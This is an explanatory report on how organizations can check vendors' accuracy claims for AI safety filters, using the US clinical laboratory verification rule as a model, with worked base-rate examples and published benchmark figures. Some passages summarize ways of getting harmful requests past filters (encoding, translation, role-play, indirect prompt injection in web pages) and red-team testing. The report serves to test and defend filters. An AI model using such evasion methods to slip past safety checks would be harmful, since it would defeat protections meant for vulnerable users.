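# How organizations can verify a vendor's claims about an AI safety filter before relying on it

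## What safety filters do and what the laboratory rule requires

A safety filter, which many vendors call a guardrail, is software that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as allowed or not allowed. It is separate from the model that writes the answers, and it usually comes from a vendor who publishes figures for how much harmful text it catches and how often it stops harmless text by mistake. The organization that puts the filter into its own service, the deployer, has to decide whether to trust those figures for its own users, whose messages may be very different from the vendor's test data.

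Clinical laboratories in the United States have the same problem with the tests they buy. Under federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1253, a laboratory must show that it can reproduce the manufacturer's claimed performance on its own premises before it reports any patient result from a newly bought test. The rule was written with blood and urine in mind, so applying it to text takes some adaptation, and in places it fits poorly.

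### Before and after the model

A filter can check the user's message before the model sees it, the model's answer before the user sees it, or both. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how the filter sold by Amazon's cloud business usually works. The filter first checks the user's message against every policy the customer has switched on, all at once to save time. If any policy triggers, the user gets a prewritten refusal instead of a model answer. If the message passes, the filter checks the model's answer too, then delivers it unchanged, replaces it with a prewritten message or masks the sensitive parts.

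Some designs run the second check only on doubtful cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) covers a filter that scores each incoming prompt, blocks those above an upper threshold, and lets those in a middle band through but also checks the answers. When the study ran the filter on incoming prompts alone, the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a collection that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. It also blocked 24 of the harmless XSTest prompts. The model behind the filter refused only three more harmless prompts, so the filter caused nearly all the mistaken refusals.

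A filter's position also changes what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, which documents a free filtering service, defines three self-harm categories: content that promotes or depicts self-harm, content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it, and content that encourages it or gives instructions. A patient in crisis writes the second kind of text, and an assistant that fails badly writes the third. The same software may check for both, but its detection rate for one is no evidence of its detection rate for the other.

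The deployer decides what happens after the filter flags a message. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. In a hospital, simply blocking a message from a suicidal patient would be among the worst responses, so it makes more sense for a flag to send the message to a nurse. With that setup, a miss leaves a patient in danger with an automated reply, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time.

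### Three kinds of filter

Early filters, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API, were hosted services with a fixed list of categories. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), these services adapted badly to new categories and could not handle long, complicated conversations with language models. Deployers can now choose among small trained classifiers, hosted services and general language models prompted to act as judges.

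A small trained classifier is a language model trained almost solely for safety labelling. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and sorts text into 14 hazard categories, while the Qwen3Guard models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, cover 119 languages and use three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. When a deployer runs such a model on its own machines, the model stays the same until somebody replaces the file.

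A hosted filter runs on the vendor's machines, and the vendor can change it. AWS periodically updates the models underneath its filters, with no action by the customer, and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and warns that customers may need to recalibrate policies built on its scores. A filter may therefore have changed since the deployer tested it.

The remaining option is to ask a general language model whether a piece of text is safe. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends a fast, cheap version of Gemini for this and supplies a sample instruction that includes "If you are unsure, say safe." That line leads to fewer false alarms but more misses. Two deployers who give the same model different instructions are using different filters, so a published performance figure for the model doesn't describe either one.

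*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems from 17 developers, including both specialized filters and general models. The best systems of each class caught 93–96% of plainly worded harmful content, and the specialized ones were typically about five times faster. On requests disguised to slip past the filter, the general models had the higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets but were slower. The right choice therefore depends on the traffic the filter will handle, so a deployer has reason to run its own tests even when a good independent ranking exists.

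### Detection, false alarms and the base rate

Take an invented hospital group that wants to put a vendor's self-harm filter on its patient message assistant. The assistant handles 20,000 messages a week. About 0.5% of them are truly about self-harm. The vendor claims that the filter detects 95% of such messages and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. If all of that is right, an average week looks like this:

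| | Truly about self-harm | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags** | 95 | 199 | 294 |
| **Filter does not flag** | 5 | 19,701 | 19,706 |
| **Total** | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The detection rate is the share of truly harmful items that the filter flags, here 95 out of 100. Laboratories call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 199 out of 19,900. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, here 100 out of 20,000. Somebody has to decide whether each message is truly harmful. That decision is called the reference label, and the tester scores the filter against it.

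Only about a third of the flags in the table (95 of 294) are correct. The vendor's two figures alone don't show this, because it also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 5%, the same filter would produce 950 correct flags and 190 false ones, so five flags in six would be correct. Test collections often have an even higher share of harmful items. The set of incoming messages that Waibl and colleagues built has 1,100 harmful items and 300 harmless ones, and a filter with the claimed rates would raise about 1,045 correct flags and three false ones on it. The filter's error rates are the same in all these cases, but the nurses' weekly workload would be very different.

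Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here. The filter in the table scores just under 99%, while a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

### What 42 CFR 493.1253 requires

The rule is part of the regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. It covers tests of moderate and high complexity but not the simple tests that the regulations call "waived". The current text is in *Title 42* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

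Paragraph (b)(1) deals with a test system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved and that the laboratory uses without modification. Before reporting patient results, the laboratory must demonstrate performance "comparable to those established by the manufacturer" in three respects:

- accuracy, meaning that the test gives the right result;
- precision, meaning that it gives the same result again on the same sample;
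- reportable range, meaning the span from the lowest to the highest value that the test measures reliably.

As part of verification, the laboratory must also check that the manufacturer's normal values, the results to expect in healthy people, are appropriate for its own patients.

Paragraph (b)(2) applies where the laboratory has modified the test, where the FDA has not cleared or approved it, or where the manufacturer gives no performance specifications. The laboratory must then establish the test's performance itself, which many laboratory professionals call validation. The characteristics it must establish also include analytical sensitivity (the smallest amount of a substance the test can detect), analytical specificity (whether the test responds to the right substance and how much other substances interfere) and any other characteristic the test needs to work.

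The two paragraphs differ because the FDA has already reviewed the manufacturer's evidence for a cleared test. The laboratory therefore needs to show only that the test performs as well with its own staff, machines and patients. Without that review, or after a change that makes it irrelevant, the laboratory has no reviewed performance to confirm.

Even a small change can count as a modification. CMS (2025), in its guidance for inspectors, includes any change that could affect the test's performance, such as a different cutoff, an omitted step, a different type of specimen or a switch between screening and diagnosis. A filter's cutoff is often a number on a settings page. Under the laboratory standard, verifying the vendor's claims would no longer be enough for a deployer who changes that number, and the deployer would have to measure the filter's performance again.

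Paragraph (b)(3) requires the laboratory to use what it has learned to decide how it will calibrate the test and run controls on it, and paragraph (c) requires it to document everything. A neighbouring section, 493.1256, requires by default one positive and one negative control for a yes-or-no test on each day of patient testing.

The laboratory must do the verification itself. According to CMS's laboratory brochure *Verification of Performance Specifications*, the manufacturer may supply a procedure and samples and help with the work, but laboratory staff must take part, and the laboratory director must approve the procedure and results before routine use begins. If someone else carried out the study, CMS inspectors expect the laboratory to show that the findings match its own performance, for instance by running samples with known values. The laboratory must also verify each instrument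 separately, even if two are the same make and model or one is an identical machine on loan.

The regulation sets no sample size, and CMS leaves the choice to the laboratory director and the technical supervisor or consultant. CMS notes that the number may vary with the test system and the volume of testing.

### How laboratories handle yes-or-no tests

A filter's verdict is more like a pregnancy test's yes or no than a cholesterol reading. Laboratories call yes-or-no tests qualitative. For some of them, CMS allows laboratories to verify the test by running known positive and known negative samples and checking that each gives the expected result.

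Advice on how many samples to run varies widely. COLA's *Verifying Performance Specifications* (2021), a primer from an organization that accredits laboratories, sets a bare minimum of two known positives and two known negatives, each run in duplicate on two different days, and requires every result to be correct. APHL's *Laboratory Test Verification and Validation Toolkit* (2024), from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, suggests at least 20 positives and 20 negatives where the manufacturer gives no guidance, and at least 95% overall agreement with the reference method.

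COLA's minimum would be a very weak check on a filter. A filter that caught only half of all self-harm messages would still flag both positives one time in four. The minimum is more defensible for a chemical assay, because positive samples differ mainly in how much of the substance they contain and because the FDA has already seen a larger study. Self-harm messages differ in nearly every way, including wording, length, language and how openly the writer speaks. APHL's pass mark is also weak for this purpose because it allows two errors in 40, so a filter could pass after catching only 18 of 20 positives, or 90%.

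The guidance also conflicts on whether precision and range apply to yes-or-no tests. The regulation makes no exception for these tests. COLA says that precision, reportable range and normal values do not apply, as long as the laboratory tests a variety of positives and negatives. APHL lists all three as required, but it treats the reportable range as little more than a list of possible answers (positive, negative, perhaps indeterminate) and has the laboratory run no samples for the normal values. *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests* (Westgard and Westgard, 2021) gives reportable range and normal values little relevance but keeps precision, which it redefines as the width of the uncertain zone around the cutoff, where the same sample tests positive on one run and negative on the next.

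Westgard and Westgard make the stronger argument about precision where filters are concerned. They distinguish tests that compute a continuous value internally and then apply a cutoff from tests that produce only a yes or a no. OpenAI's service is the first kind, since it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A general model told to answer "safe" or "unsafe" is the second kind. Either kind may give a different verdict when it checks the same message again, so the deployer can measure precision in both cases, but it needs scores to see how close a message was to the cutoff.

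Range matters for a filter because its inputs have limits. A filter may work on short English messages and fail on long ones or on Spanish. CMS's principle for tests with numerical results, that a laboratory may report only results within the levels it has verified, therefore makes good sense here. Some of the guidance drops the range requirement for yes-or-no tests because their results have no top or bottom, but that argument does not transfer well to filters. Filters are easier to verify than laboratory tests in one respect, because CMS does not ask for a comparison between operators when the system is fully automated.

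### The requirements side by side

| Laboratory requirement | Source | Equivalent for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (b)(1) and (b)(2) | Detection rate and false-alarm rate on items with reference labels |
| Precision | (b)(1) and (b)(2) | Repeatability: how often the same item gets the same verdict on resubmission |
| Reportable range | (b)(1) and (b)(2) | Verified range: the languages, subjects, lengths and formats in which the deployer has shown that the filter works |
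| Normal values that suit the laboratory's patients | (b)(1) and (b)(2) | False-alarm rate on the deployer's own ordinary messages |
| Analytical sensitivity | (b)(2) | The faintest or most indirect harmful wording that the filter still flags |
| Analytical specificity and interfering substances | (b)(2) | Behaviour on harmless text that resembles harmful text, and on harmful text buried in other material |
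| Control procedures | (b)(3) | A control set: fixed, labelled items that the deployer reruns on a schedule |
| Documentation | (c) | A dated record of the filter's version, its settings, the test items and the results |
| Separate verification of each instrument | CMS guidance | Separate verification of each installation, including the input side and the output side |
| Approval by the laboratory director | CMS guidance | Approval by a named person at the deployer, who sets the pass mark before the test |

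The row on normal values is the least obvious. A laboratory checks which test values are normal for healthy people in its own patient population, because the normal range varies with age and sex. The hospital group should similarly check what harmless messages look like in its own inbox. Patients write about accidental double doses, bleeding, wounds, and a parent's death. These messages are ordinary in a hospital, but they share many words with messages about self-harm. Waibl and colleagues chose harmless items that were unambiguously harmless. A vendor who did the same could honestly measure a 1% false-alarm rate, but the hospital's rate would be higher.

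### Where the comparison strains

No regulator has cleared the hospital group's filter. On a strict reading, that puts it under paragraph (b)(2), so the hospital must establish performance from scratch, whatever the vendor has published. The closest thing to clearance is a narrow UK scheme. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can require online services to use accredited technology against terrorism content and child sexual abuse material. Under Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), developers submit evidence, assessors grade it, and a tool needs at least 80 points out of 100 for the evaluation of its performance. The draft sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and Ofcom states that accreditation is neither approval nor endorsement. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026)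 on 4 September. Even if such a scheme covered self-harm, a hospital could not rely on it the way a laboratory relies on the FDA.

Under a looser and more practical reading, a claim can be verified if the vendor has stated a level of performance that someone else could check. The hypothetical vendor has done this with its 95% and 1% figures, so the hospital can verify the claim in the ordinary sense of the word. But because the FDA hasn't reviewed those figures, the hospital should test more heavily than a laboratory would and include the extra characteristics from (b)(2).

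Some real vendors provide less information. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one number per category, including 0.841 for self-harm and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The number is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance over every possible cutoff ("precision" here means the share of flags that are correct, not precision in the laboratory sense). It doesn't give the detection rate or false-alarm rate at any particular cutoff, so a deployer has no claim about those rates to verify and must establish them itself. The same is true for anyone who writes their own instruction for a general language model to filter content, which is roughly this field's equivalent of a test that a laboratory develops in-house.

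Reference materials are also scarce. A laboratory can buy control material with a known value, reuse old samples from proficiency testing, or split a specimen and run half of it on a method that already works, but there is little to buy for self-harm messages. The collection by Waibl and colleagues contains 100 self-harm prompts (30 that the team wrote, 40 from existing datasets and 30 that a model generated), and two of the researchers approved every one. It leaves out borderline cases, which are likely to be the hardest messages a hospital receives. CMS warns laboratories about a similar problem, the "matrix effect", in which a manufactured sample behaves differently from a patient's because of what surrounds the substance being measured. A filter may likewise catch a synthetic message about self-harm more easily than the same thought in the middle of a message about something else, such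 as a parking complaint.

Some users also try to evade the filter. Tests on blood samples do not face this problem, so no characteristic on the laboratory list deals with evasion, unless one reads it into the catch-all at the end of (b)(2). Waibl and colleagues tested 13 evasion techniques, including encoding the request, translating it into a less common language and wrapping it in a role-play. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run and found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them, but judged them ready only where the deployer cooperates and the users have low to medium capability. Most patients who write about self-harm are not trying to evade the filter, but a few may word a question about their medicines to hide its purpose. Unless the vendor tested messages like that, its 95% figure does not cover them.

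## What deploying organizations do now before they rely on a filter

Researchers have interviewed teams that build products on language models and surveyed US hospitals about their prediction software, but they did not ask either group about testing safety filters. The best evidence therefore comes from related kinds of software and from engineers' published accounts of their own work.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source on ordinary product teams. It is based on interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with 19 people who build products on other companies' language models in fields including health care, law, education and city services. One interviewee worked on content moderation and another on filtering media content. The interviewees describe in some detail what they do, but a sample this small, recruited through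 professional networks, social media and conferences, can't show how common a practice is.

### Vendor defaults and hand-written prompts

The easiest option is to switch the product on with its default settings and trust the published figures. One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that some teams "launch without evaluating". This gives the deployer no evidence about its own users. But if the vendor has published figures for a cutoff, keeping the default means that those figures describe the cutoff in use. This approach may be enough for a profanity filter on an internal tool.

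Most teams do a little more. Twelve of the 19 interviewees began with what they called "vibe checks", typing in prompts and judging the results by feel. Only three could explain what they did with any clarity. One of them, building a creative writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters and scored each result out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but still described the outcome as based on vibes. Larger companies also depend on manual work. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. In that study, teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual tests, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

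Trying prompts by hand can quickly reveal gross faults, such as a filter that is not connected or that ignores Spanish, but it is a very poor way to check a detection rate. Suppose a hospital nurse writes ten self-harm messages and the filter flags all ten. A filter that detects 95% of such messages, as the vendor claims, would pass that test about 60% of the time, and one that detects 90% would pass about 35% of the time. A pass is therefore only weak evidence that the filter detects 95% rather than 90%, and a filter that meets the claim would still fail about 40% of the time. The nurse's messages are also likely to be more direct than what patients write.

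### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a published collection of test items with reference labels. Several interviewees consulted benchmarks and leaderboards when choosing a model, and one used them to narrow the search. None reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for their team's purposes.

The interviewee who worked on content moderation reported results as an F1 score, because colleagues could understand a single number. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends heavily on the base rate. At the vendor's claimed rates, the hospital group's filter would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but 0.48 on the hospital's real traffic. A deployer who compared the two scores would conclude that the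 filter had failed, although its error rates were as claimed.

Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows how engineers can run this kind of test on a laptop. EvalHub is free, open-source software for testing AI systems. The engineer installs it, names a filter configuration and a benchmark, starts the run with one command and prints the results with another. The benchmark configuration lists the public datasets to use, the columns that hold the prompts and their labels, and which labels mean the filter should block a prompt or let it through. EvalHub comes with two ready-made benchmarks, neither designed for messages from patients in crisis. One covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, and the other covers toxicity and profanity.

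The guide compares two prompt injection filters. One matches text patterns, and the other is a trained classifier based on DeBERTa, a compact language model.

| | Pattern matching | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate** | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| **Median time per prompt** | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |

The pattern filter, which Red Hat describes as marginally better than a coin flip, scored worse than a filter that blocked everything would have. The reported rates imply that about 57% of the test prompts were attacks, so blocking everything would have scored 57%. Red Hat does warn that a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test set with no harmless prompts, and it advises engineers to include both attacks and harmless prompts.

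On the benchmark, 98% of the classifier's flags were correct. At a base rate of 0.5% and with the same error rates, about 15% would be correct.

Measured against the laboratory's list, the workflow covers accuracy well and most of the rest thinly or not at all:

| Laboratory step | Red Hat's workflow |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Covered, with separate results for prompts to block and prompts to allow |
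| Precision | Omitted; the guide gives one run per filter |
| Reportable range | Omitted; the results are pooled, with no breakdown by language, length or format |
| Normal values in the laboratory's own patients | Omitted; the harmless prompts come from public datasets |
| Pass mark set before the test | Omitted; Red Hat judges the classifier reasonable after seeing its score |
| Controls | Partly covered; staff could rerun the fixed benchmark, but the guide sets no schedule |
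| Documentation | Partly covered; each run has a name, a job number and stored results |

The printed results also leave out the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound. The guide compares the two filters with each other, not with any figure a vendor has promised. Red Hat suggests that engineers build their own benchmarks on the same foundation. A hospital could write down a pass mark, put its own labelled messages into the same format and run the test several times. The software part would be easy, but the hospital would still need to collect and label the messages.

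### Red-teamers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of how organizations practise red-teaming, reports that large technology companies and government agencies have adopted it, often assuming that one approach will suit every case. Of the 19 interviewees, 15 described working with experts, including lawyers who checked legal answers and red-teamers who looked for questions the system could not handle.

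GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, says it tested two public-facing chatbots before launch, using its own list of risks and prompts of increasing complexity. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that the people responsible for the chatbots had worried about attacks and became more confident after the tests. GovTech used a language model to judge whether each chatbot had refused a request. That is a sensible way to test a whole service, but it would not verify a filter vendor's claim, because a refusal may come from the chatbot's underlying model and not from a filter.

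Red-teamers can prove that a particular failure is possible, but they can't estimate how often it happens because they choose their attempts for difficulty. If a red-teamer gets 30 out of 50 disguised self-harm requests past the hospital's filter, the vendor's 95% figure may still be right for ordinary patients. But the hospital now knows that the filter can miss the few patients who disguise their requests, and it can add those 30 requests to its test set.

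### Log-only trials

In a log-only trial, the filter checks live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Software makers commonly recommend this. Lin (2026), in *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, advises one maker's customers to start with a narrow policy in monitor mode, inspect the false alarms and delays, then enforce it at the smallest useful scope. Laravel AI Guardrails' *Best practices*, the documentation for a package that web developers add to their applications, gives similar advice and tells them to begin enforcing "once the monitor data looks clean". These recommendations don't show how many customers follow them.

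A log-only trial is the most direct check on false alarms, because it uses the deployer's own harmless messages. It is a much weaker check on misses. Suppose the hospital group runs its filter this way for a week and the vendor's figures hold. Staff read all 294 flagged messages and find that 199 are false alarms. Since nearly all of the 20,000 messages are harmless, they can estimate the false-alarm rate at about 1%.

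The five missed messages are among the 19,706 that the filter did not flag, and staff would have to read nearly 4,000 of those to expect to find one. If the filter detected only 70% of self-harm messages, it would miss 30 in the week. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would still contain none of the 30 about one time in five, so finding no misses in a sample wouldn't rule out a detection rate this low. Counting the correct flags doesn't reveal the detection rate either, because nobody knows how many patients wrote about self-harm that week.

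The hospital also needs a nurse to read the flagged messages every day during the trial, because some will come from patients in danger.

### A local labelled set

The most demanding practice is for an organization to collect its own messages, give each one a reference label and score the filter against the labels. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has described doing this for its AI agents. Its engineers took anonymized records from agents the company runs internally, because these contained odd cases that scripted attacks had missed. They labelled each conversation safe or unsafe, noted false positives and false negatives, and used the collection for automated tests. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had likewise built a set of reference answers with written guidelines for the people rating them.

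Of these practices, only a local labelled set can give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate on the kind of messages the deployer handles. The labels are its weak point, because if the hospital's labellers define self-harm differently from the vendor's, the hospital can measure a shortfall even when the filter works as the vendor intended.

### How many hospitals test on their own data

Hospitals are the one group of deployers with national figures on local testing. The figures concern predictive AI, meaning software that estimates a risk for each patient, such as the risk of readmission. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals every year, and in 2024 it asked what share of their predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance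 of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers for the federal health technology office:

| Evaluated on local data for | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI. Just over half of the hospitals in the survey's target group responded, and the analysts weighted the answers to represent the rest.

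*New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports lower evaluation rates, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, from a study of the 2023 survey. Those numbers appear to count only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models. Chang and colleagues found 63% and 44% for 2023 on that measure, so practice seems to have improved in 2024. Including hospitals that evaluated only a few models raises the 2023 figures to 80% and 73%.

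Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) report in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that, of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 47% did all three kinds of check for most or all of their models and 33% did none of them to that extent. More than a quarter of those 33% were already using generative AI in their records systems.

Even the higher figures probably overstate how many hospitals would meet a laboratory's standard. The AHA did not ask how many patients each evaluation covered, whether anyone had set a pass mark, or whether the hospital finished before relying on the model. A hospital that compared 50 scores with 50 charts could truthfully answer "all models". The person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, answered the survey. Of these respondents, 15% didn't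 know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy, so the results of any checks at their hospitals had not reached them.

There is even less data on patient message assistants. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 32% of hospitals had a patient-facing chatbot in 2025, and that 83% of those hospitals got it solely from sources other than their main records vendor, but they did not analyse testing. In its 2026 questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks what share of generative AI tools hospitals have evaluated on their own data. The questionnaire has no item on safety filters, and its example of accuracy is "usefulness of generated text", so a hospital could check that its chatbot's answers were useful, never test the self-harm filter, and still report that it had evaluated the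 tool.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

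*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic's fact sheet gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes as "substantially worse" than the developer's figure. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study.

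Much of the disagreement was about reference labels, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise and did not capture what matters to patients. The Michigan team also excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, since an alert at that point helps nobody. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, so it may sometimes have been detecting a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

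Performance also depended on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other hospitals' tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So the model could match the vendor's figure at some hospitals, but each hospital had to test it locally to find out whether it was one of them.

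Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and this time the AUC it reported held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. The old model kept running silently, like a filter in log-only mode, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients, and they found that the new one was better at every site.

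Even when the AUC was good, a hospital could not use it to choose a cutoff. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At that detection rate, the false-alarm rate was about 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth in Ohio. Some of this variation may come from the software, because each health system used a copy tuned to its own past patients. But a hospital that had borrowed another's cutoff could have had far more alarms, or far more missed cases, than it expected.

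### Why deployers stop short

Labelling is slow and expensive, especially when harmful items are rare. To collect 100 real self-harm messages from ordinary traffic, the hospital group would have to read about 20,000 messages. At 20 seconds each, that would take one reader 111 hours, and having a second person label every message would double the time. People interviewed by Van der Maden and colleagues complained that experts were expensive to recruit and that internal testers found the work boring and slow.

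Small organizations have fewer people to spare. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger system had evaluated most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Money probably explains some of this gap, though the two groups differ in other ways. Responsibility is also often divided. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, whereas a laboratory has one director who must approve the results.

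Patient messages are also private, so a hospital can't simply give them to an outside labelling firm or paste them into a public testing tool. Some methods partly solve this problem. The four health systems in the second sepsis study each analysed their own patients and pooled only the results. Laravel AI Guardrails removes personal details from its logs by default, and it can store a scrambled code in place of each message. The code protects the patient well, but reviewers can't label a message they can't read.

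Contract terms that restrict bulk testing of a hosted filter or forbid the customer to publish the results may make verification harder. Van der Maden and colleagues did not include contracts or privacy among the five main challenges they identified, but this may only mean that their interviewees, most of whom were testing their own products, met other obstacles first.

Interviewees spoke more clearly about pressure to launch. One said that when testers report a problem late in development, everybody says no, pushes the product live and promises to deal with it later. Another had asked what the team would do if the product scored poorly on how well its answers matched its source documents. The best answer was that they would watch for trends, and the interviewee added, "when I ask if we'd pull the product for bad scores, no one answers". Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning test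 results into decisions.

With a whole chatbot, part of that trouble is technical, because a bad answer may come from the prompt, the model or the search system behind it. A filter has fewer possible sources of error. The hospital can move the cutoff, add a second filter, have nurses read more messages or decline to buy. But it may not have agreed before the test which result would lead to which of these. Without that agreement, even a published failure may change little. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still using the original sepsis model. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing their own validation.

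## How vendors' figures compare with independent tests

Several research groups have tested safety filters they did not make, so deployers can compare some vendors' figures with independent results. The figures are sometimes close, but sometimes they differ by 50 percentage points or more, usually because the tests contained different kinds of text.

### What vendors publish

NeuralTrust, which sells filters, gives unusually detailed results. In a test from July 2026, its jailbreak detector, set to a cutoff of 0.85, caught 92.0% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless prompts. NeuralTrust built the test set itself. It contains 21,600 prompts in nine languages, with wording from industries such as banking and airlines, and half of the prompts are attacks. A deployer could verify this kind of claim because it includes both error rates and the cutoff that produced them.

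The comparison with competitors is weaker. NeuralTrust ran the same prompts through Amazon's and Microsoft's filters and claims leads of 18 and 59 percentage points "at matched false-positive rates". Its own results show that the rates did not match:

| Filter | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust, cutoff 0.85 | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| NeuralTrust, cutoff 0.95 | 91.2% | 2.1% |
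| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, most sensitive setting | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shields | 33.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose a service receives 20,000 messages a week and 100 of them are attacks. At these rates, NeuralTrust's filter would catch 92 attacks and raise about 458 false alarms, while Amazon's would catch 74 and raise at most ten false alarms. Some deployers would prefer Amazon's result. NeuralTrust published no figures at a cutoff strict enough for a fair comparison, so it is unclear whether its filter would still catch more attacks if its false alarms were as rare as Amazon's. NeuralTrust acknowledges a "home-field advantage" because the test follows its own categories of attack.

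NeuralTrust's highest figure is 99.8% detection of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in documents or web pages that a model reads. The company tested the filter on examples held back from the collection it used for training. This is normal practice in machine learning, but it doesn't show how well the filter handles documents from other sources. Even within this collection, the filter caught only 81.1% of the 53 injections aimed at AI agents that browse the web.

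Other vendors publish a single score. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version of its Qwen3Guard classifier an average F1 score of 90.0 on seven public collections of English prompts. Deployers can treat the filter's "controversial" label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the average uses whichever mode scored better on each collection. Strict mode scored better on five of the seven, but its average across all seven was 86.2. A deployer has to choose one mode before knowing which will work better, so it can't expect the 90.0.

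An F1 score also doesn't show the rates of missed harmful requests and false alarms separately. At least one of the seven collections, HarmBench, contains only harmful requests, so the score on it doesn't reflect false alarms.

Vendors often come first in their own comparisons. Waibl and colleagues note that the AI Guardrails Index, which ranks 24 systems, comes from a vendor whose own products top most of its categories. *Exstill* (2026) is one exception. It compares its developers' Polyglot-DC filters with four public ones and finds that the larger Polyglot-DC model recognizes harm slightly less well than a mid-sized Qwen3Guard but raises far fewer false alarms. The paper uses the same scoring method as Alibaba, taking the better result from two modes.

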